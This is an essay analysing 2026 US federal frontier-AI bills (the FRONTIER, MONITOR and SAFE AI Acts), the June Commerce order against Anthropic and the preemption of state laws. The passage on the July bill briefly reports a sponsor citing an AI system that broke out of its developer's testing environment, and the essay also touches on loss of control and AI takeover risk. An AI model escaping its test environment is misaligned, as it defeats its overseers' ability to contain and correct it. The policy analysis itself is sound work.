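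OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how much power the government should have over model releases. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) explains that OpenAI's plan would require a federal evaluation before release but would not let the evaluator block a model. If the evaluator missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. Two days before the June 12 order, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block or reverse a release that failed testing. Anthropic therefore objected to the order's process and evidence, not to the government having the power to stop a model.

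Some groundwork for a statute already exists. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the June order created a government test for when a model has become dangerous, which any mandatory system would need. Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) argues that a licensing system for weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech.

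Libertarians can object that a statute would make the power permanent and easier to use. A court that doubts Commerce's authority over chatbots under export law would have much less reason to doubt it under a law written for AI. A statute would therefore restrain officials only if it defined the danger narrowly and gave companies a quick appeal. A vague statute could give officials more discretion than they have now.

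### Whether a state could have acted or interfered

No state could have issued this order, because states don't administer federal export controls. A state might have used its police power to ban a dangerous model within its borders, but none of the three state laws on frontier AI lets officials withdraw a model. Only California's law, SB 53, was in force in June, and Anthropic probably didn't have to report Amazon's jailbreak under it, because the jailbreak doesn't seem to count as a critical safety incident.

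A state attorney general could have sued Anthropic under general consumer-protection law if the company had exaggerated its safeguards. A lawsuit would have taken longer than a letter from Commerce, and the state would have had to prove that customers were misled. The emergency shutdown power that Newsom proposed in November would be faster, but it wouldn't give California the intelligence or technical staff of the federal agencies.

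State law couldn't have restrained the Commerce Department either, because states can't control how a federal agency uses a federal statute. If a state had required Anthropic to keep serving its residents, a valid federal order would have overridden that requirement. At most, a state could have sued, for example because its own agencies had lost access. State disclosure laws can help indirectly, if they cover the model, by letting the public compare the company's risk assessments with the government's claims.

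Preempting the state laws would therefore not have changed what happened in June. The White House wants Congress to override those laws partly so that companies can plan around one set of rules. California's SB 53 took effect three months after it was signed, whereas Anthropic, by Ball's account, got about 90 minutes' notice from the federal government. An emergency order can't come with months of warning, but Congress could specify in advance, by statute, what would justify one.

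## The FRONTIER Act and the state laws it would replace

Eight days before the June export order, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft statute on frontier AI. They then turned part of it into the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous model under written rules. The proposal went through three versions in six months, none of which Congress has passed. The versions differ most in their effect on state law. The June draft would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. The July bill would displace state rules on only three subjects, but with no end date. Trahan's November revision would let states keep stricter rules.

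### The June draft

The Great American AI Act was 269 pages long, and many of its 45 sections had little to do with catastrophic risk. One would have required employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor.

Its rules for frontier developers, as the Future of Privacy Forum describes them, would have applied to companies with more than $50 million in revenue and a model above the state laws' threshold of 10^26 calculations. Most duties would have fallen on larger companies, which would have had to publish a safety framework. Developers would have had 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone faced imminent death or serious injury. Fines could have reached $1 million a day for each violation.

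The draft went beyond the state laws in two ways. Every six months, a federally licensed auditor would have assessed whether a large developer's precautions were adequate and whether the company had kept its promises. The Commerce Department could have set a minimum quality for the documents that companies publish. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have run the system on $100 million a year. Bullock considered this the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but noted that a developer might not have to act on the auditor's findings. He also thought the draft's whistleblower protection added little, because it covered only employees who reported a violation of federal law.

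In exchange, the three-year bar would have applied to state laws on development, which the draft defined broadly to include choosing what to train a model for, training and fine-tuning it, and deciding whether it was ready for release.

### Bullock and the slaughterhouse case

No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating," so nobody can be sure how courts would read it. Bullock places its scope between those of two familiar phrases. A ban on state laws "relating to" AI development would displace almost anything that mentions the subject. The federal law on spam email displaces only state laws that "expressly" regulate commercial email, so a judge can start from the words of the state law. Bullock expects courts to treat the June draft's phrase as a test of what a state law does, regardless of how that law is worded.

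His main precedent is *National Meat Association v. Harris*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in 2012. A federal statute bars states from adding their own requirements for how slaughterhouses operate. California had banned the sale of meat from animals that could not walk, and argued that a sales ban was not a rule about slaughterhouses. The Court disagreed, because the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses." Otherwise a state could impose any slaughterhouse rule by banning the sale of meat produced in some other way. In 2023 the Court rejected a challenge to California's later ban on pork from cruelly confined pigs, but the producers had relied on the Constitution's limits on state law, not on a federal preemption clause.

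Suppose a state forbids companies to offer children a chatbot that says it is sentient. If an operator can comply by adding a filter, the law regulates how the operator offers the chatbot. If the operator can comply only by retraining the model, a court that followed the slaughterhouse case could treat the law as an order to retrain. The law's validity would then depend on whether a filter works, so the law might bind one company and not another, or become valid once someone developed a better filter.

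Bullock lists several laws that the June draft would almost certainly have displaced, including California's law on disclosing training data, Colorado's current act on automated decisions, and a Texas law that forbids developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. He was unsure about chatbot laws such as Idaho's. Some commentators thought the draft would displace only the three state laws on catastrophic risk, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would leave California's chatbot and deepfake laws in place.

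Bullock's reading is plausible but not certain. He acknowledges that the meat statute and the others he cites have broader preemption language than the draft. A court could read "specifically" as a limit and hold that the draft does not preempt a state law that affects training without being aimed at it.

### The July bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced on July 23 as H.R. 9925, imposes more duties on larger companies:

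- Every frontier developer, meaning any company that has trained a model above the same computing threshold, must publish a report with each new model. It must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past three years. It must also publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit of whether it does so, and register its main owners.
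- A very large developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. A licensed private organization must also assess, at least every six months, whether its precautions are adequate.

The $1 billion spending test matches the one in Dean Ball's draft statute, and the licensed assessors are the independent verification organizations he favors. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Those requirements would address Bullock's complaint that California can't make xAI publish more than a barebones document.

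The bill would also close the gap in incident reporting that the July break-ins exposed, by counting loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and one of the sponsors, mentioned a system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

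Most violations would carry fines of up to $1 million a day. State attorneys general who opt in would receive the incident reports and could sue under the federal law, though a federal suit over the same violation would pause theirs.

Read literally, the bill's standard for adequate precautions lets a developer skip safeguards that are worth their cost. Precautions meet the standard if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model will probably bring $100 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of doing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, so the model passes, even if a $1 billion safeguard would halve the risk and so reduce the expected damage by $25 billion. A better test would require each further safeguard that is worth its cost.

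The bill also only partly fixes the problem Bullock found with auditors' findings. A very large developer must tell its assessor within 14 days what it will do about each recommendation, and the assessor must give an opinion on whether that is enough. But the bill does not directly require the company to follow the recommendations, and it leaves the "circumstances mandating corrective action" to later rules.

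### The power to suspend a model

Section 8 lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk."

The Secretary can begin with a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time. The company then has ten days to ask for a hearing, and Commerce must decide within 30 days of the request. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it on a new finding. Anyone who willfully violates an order faces up to ten years in prison.

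If the bill had been law in June, Commerce would have had to give Anthropic its reasons and the information behind them, and tell Congress within three days. A jailbreak that exposed a few software flaws probably did not threaten more than 50 people or risk a billion dollars of damage. But no court could have reviewed the evidence quickly, because the bill bars judges from reviewing a provisional order until Commerce issues a final one, except on constitutional claims. Fable was offline for 19 days, and a provisional order could last more than twice as long.

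The bill also makes Section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This clause is an attempt to set the limit on national-security agencies that Ball's draft lacked, but officials could get around it by giving another reason for a restriction, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival. The clause also protects only models above the computing threshold. Anthropic's Mythos models may fall below that threshold, in which case Commerce could not use Section 8 against them but could still use export controls.

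### Four state laws under the three versions

The July bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, or incident reporting. It exempts generally applicable laws, laws on the use of AI, laws protecting minors and rules on a state's own use of AI. The table shows how the bill would probably affect four kinds of state law.

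| State law | June draft | July bill | November revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Displaced for three years | Disclosure and incident reporting displaced with no end date; whistleblower protection stays | Stays where stricter |
| Colorado's 2026 act on automated decisions | Duties on developers at risk; notices to applicants probably stay | Stays | Stays |
| A chatbot law that companies can meet only by retraining | Displaced on Bullock's reading | Stays | Stays |
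| New York's pricing notice | Stays | Stays | Stays |

All the sponsors' talk of a national standard is about SB 53, yet it is not quite clear whether the July bill would override that law. A court would have to decide whether an obligation that California imposed in 2025 is "new." The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, says the bill would take precedence over new state laws, but the bill also forbids states to "enforce" such obligations, which suggests that it covers existing ones.

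Bullock seems too confident that the June draft would displace all of Colorado's act. The draft could have displaced the documentation requirements for developers, but it spared laws on conduct after deployment, such as a landlord explaining why software counted against a tenant. The July bill would not displace the act, because the act has nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

The change protects the chatbot law most. The July bill expressly preserves state laws on harm to minors, and none of the three subjects on which it would override state law covers how a chatbot behaves. A state could therefore require a developer to retrain a model that encouraged users to harm themselves, whether they were minors or adults. New York's pricing notice requirement would stay in force under every version because it applies to the shop that uses the software.

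### How close the July bill comes to one-to-one preemption

Bullock argues that preemption should match federal policy, a principle he calls one-to-one preemption. It would let Congress replace state rules on disclosure, audits and incidents with stronger federal ones. He objected to the June draft partly on political grounds, because it would have overridden child-safety laws, which have powerful supporters, without including any child-safety provisions. He was more worried about laws that states had not yet passed. He thought that as AI systems improved, legislatures would probably adopt rules between 2027 and 2029 that were politically unrealistic in 2026, and that the draft would have blocked many of them.

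The July bill came much closer to his proposal, and he praised it as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction" in Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They’re Saying*. But the ban on state rules is still broader than the federal duties:

- The federal duties apply only to developers and models above the computing threshold, while the ban covers anyone who builds an AI model. The Under Secretary can raise the threshold but not lower it. If a dangerous model needed less computation, a state could not require a safety disclosure for it and the federal law would not.
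- States could not require developers to report the "material failure of a safety mitigation," which would include a serious jailbreak. The bill's own list of reportable incidents leaves such failures out.
- The ban has no delayed start, while large developers have a year to publish their frameworks and the licensed assessments begin later still.

In another respect, the ban is oddly narrow. It covers disclosure, audits and reporting, but not stricter rules about what a developer may build. Governor Newsom's proposed cap on AI that improves AI falls under none of the three subjects, so California could apparently impose the cap but could not require an outside audit of whether companies obeyed it. A court might strike down the cap for obstructing the federal scheme, but the bill does not settle the point.

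### A ceiling or a floor

The sponsors of the July bill wanted a ceiling on the three subjects. Trahan said then that it would give developers "a single, clear national standard to build on." Without a ceiling, a very large developer would face at least four outside reviews a year: two federal assessments, one federal audit and the Illinois audit. If ten more states copied Illinois, that minimum would rise to fourteen. Companies with $5 billion in revenue could pay for the reviews, but there may not be enough qualified auditors, and experts who repeat a check for another state can't spend that time on more useful work.

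Ball and Rozenshtein objected that SB 1047 would let one state decide for the whole country. That objection is also stronger when a federal system has already checked the model, because an auditor working under one state's rules might demand changes to a model that federal assessors had approved.

There was also a political reason. Obernolte had supported the ten-year bar on state laws, and Bullock describes the June draft as a true bargain in which Obernolte accepted federal duties and Trahan accepted preemption.

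Supporters of a floor argue that a statute written in 2026 will soon be out of date, and that states can respond faster. Three states passed laws on catastrophic risk in less than a year while Congress passed none. Bullock feared that even the June draft, whose ban would have ended after three years, might lock in an inadequate framework because federal laws are so hard to pass. The July ban would stay in force unless Congress repealed it. In September a coalition told Senate leaders that Congress "should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards," in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The coalition included both the progressive group Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, which conservatives tend to favor.

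There is a good case for a federal ceiling on audit requirements, because audits are expensive and need scarce experts. The case is weak for incident reports, because a company can send the same report to the federal government and California at almost no cost, and the July bill already lets state attorneys general receive copies. The case for a ceiling is even weaker before the federal audits exist.

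### If the federal duties disappear

A ceiling is also risky because the ban on state rules could outlast the federal duties that justify it. A developer might challenge the duty to publish a safety framework as compelled speech, as xAI did in challenging California's law on disclosing training data. If a court struck down that duty, it would have to decide whether the rest of the statute survives, and the July bill contains no instruction on this point. Courts usually remove only the invalid part, although in *Murphy v. NCAA* the Supreme Court struck down the whole sports-betting law. If the ban survived, developers would have no federal duty to publish a framework, and states could not impose one.

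The same thing could happen without a lawsuit. A future Under Secretary could raise the thresholds until hardly any company met them, or write minimum requirements that demand almost nothing. Officials could also stop enforcing the duties, as they largely have with disparate impact. State attorneys general could still sue under the FRONTIER Act, which is a useful safeguard, but only to enforce the duties that remained.

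Congress could avoid both problems by ending each state rule only when the federal rule on the same subject takes effect, and reviving the state rule if the federal rule lapses or a court blocks it. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on AI auditing, supported the bill but asked in July for the first of these provisions, so that state laws would not end before their replacements were ready. A federal floor would avoid the problem because state law stays in force.

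### The revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

By early December, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI, and none would preempt stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared Trahan's revision with Senator Adam Schiff's (D-California) MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

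| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Trahan (D) | Schiff (D) | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Release of a model | Government can block it | Requires government approval | Model must meet federal standards; government can block it |
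| Limits on how fast capabilities grow | No | No | Regulator may require them |

Trahan's revision keeps the approach of the July bill and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its main change is the floor.

The MONITOR Act is a licensing law. Because it would let states set stricter rules, a federal license would not guarantee that a company could release its model in every state. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does informally, though a company would at least know it needed approval. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and compared AI to social media, which Congress had left to regulate itself.

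The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced its outline on November 19, and the sponsors released the draft about two weeks later. The draft treats the destruction of humanity by AI itself as a serious possibility, one Beyer had raised with Ball. The regulator could require companies to set limits on how quickly their models' capabilities grow and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. In practice, it could forbid a company from fully automating its AI research.

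The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. This would help victims of ordinary accidents, who would no longer depend on how a court applies negligence law. Liability would do less about the largest disasters, because a bankrupt company can't pay, so the safety standards matter more for those.

Government evaluators would avoid a weakness of the other two bills, which rely on private organizations. In the July version of the FRONTIER Act, licensed assessors are immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim can prove willful misconduct. The immunity may persuade firms to enter a risky business, but it removes one reason for them to be careful, and the main remaining reason is the threat of losing their license. The disadvantage of government testing is that Commerce would have to compete with AI companies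 to hire many experts. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, though the Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. Hashim considers the delay the draft's biggest problem.

### Support, opposition and the November elections

The House Democratic Commission on AI came out against the June draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for stricter rules on technology companies, told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling."

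The July bill won over many of the critics. Its six sponsors were evenly split between the parties. Trahan's office published praise from safety advocates and from Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who liked that the bill focused on a handful of companies and left the rest of the industry alone. Sponsors naturally choose favorable comments for their press releases, and some of the praise was conditional. The advocacy group Encode AI called the bill a step in the right direction in July, then signed the September letter demanding a floor and binding federal standards.

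LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after the day the bill was introduced and referred to two House committees. On September 17, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill approved by a committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

Preemption was still popular among Senate negotiators that month. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that their draft would have imposed a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws. In October, Anthropic circulated its own draft bill to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now. The same month, the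 Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presented Maria Cantwell's six principles for governing frontier AI.

Democrats won both houses in the November elections and take control in January 2027. That puts Cantwell in line to lead the committee and makes a bill that sets a federal floor more likely to reach a vote. The current bills expire when this Congress ends, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

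A floor will still be hard to enact. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump can veto any that pass. In March, the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws and not to create a new AI regulator, and all three bills do the opposite on both points. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor. Trahan says she is still talking to Obernolte, but he has not sponsored the version with a floor.

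The administration is adopting part of the plan without Congress. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Federal audits may therefore begin before Congress has decided who may conduct them, what they must cover or whether states can require their own.
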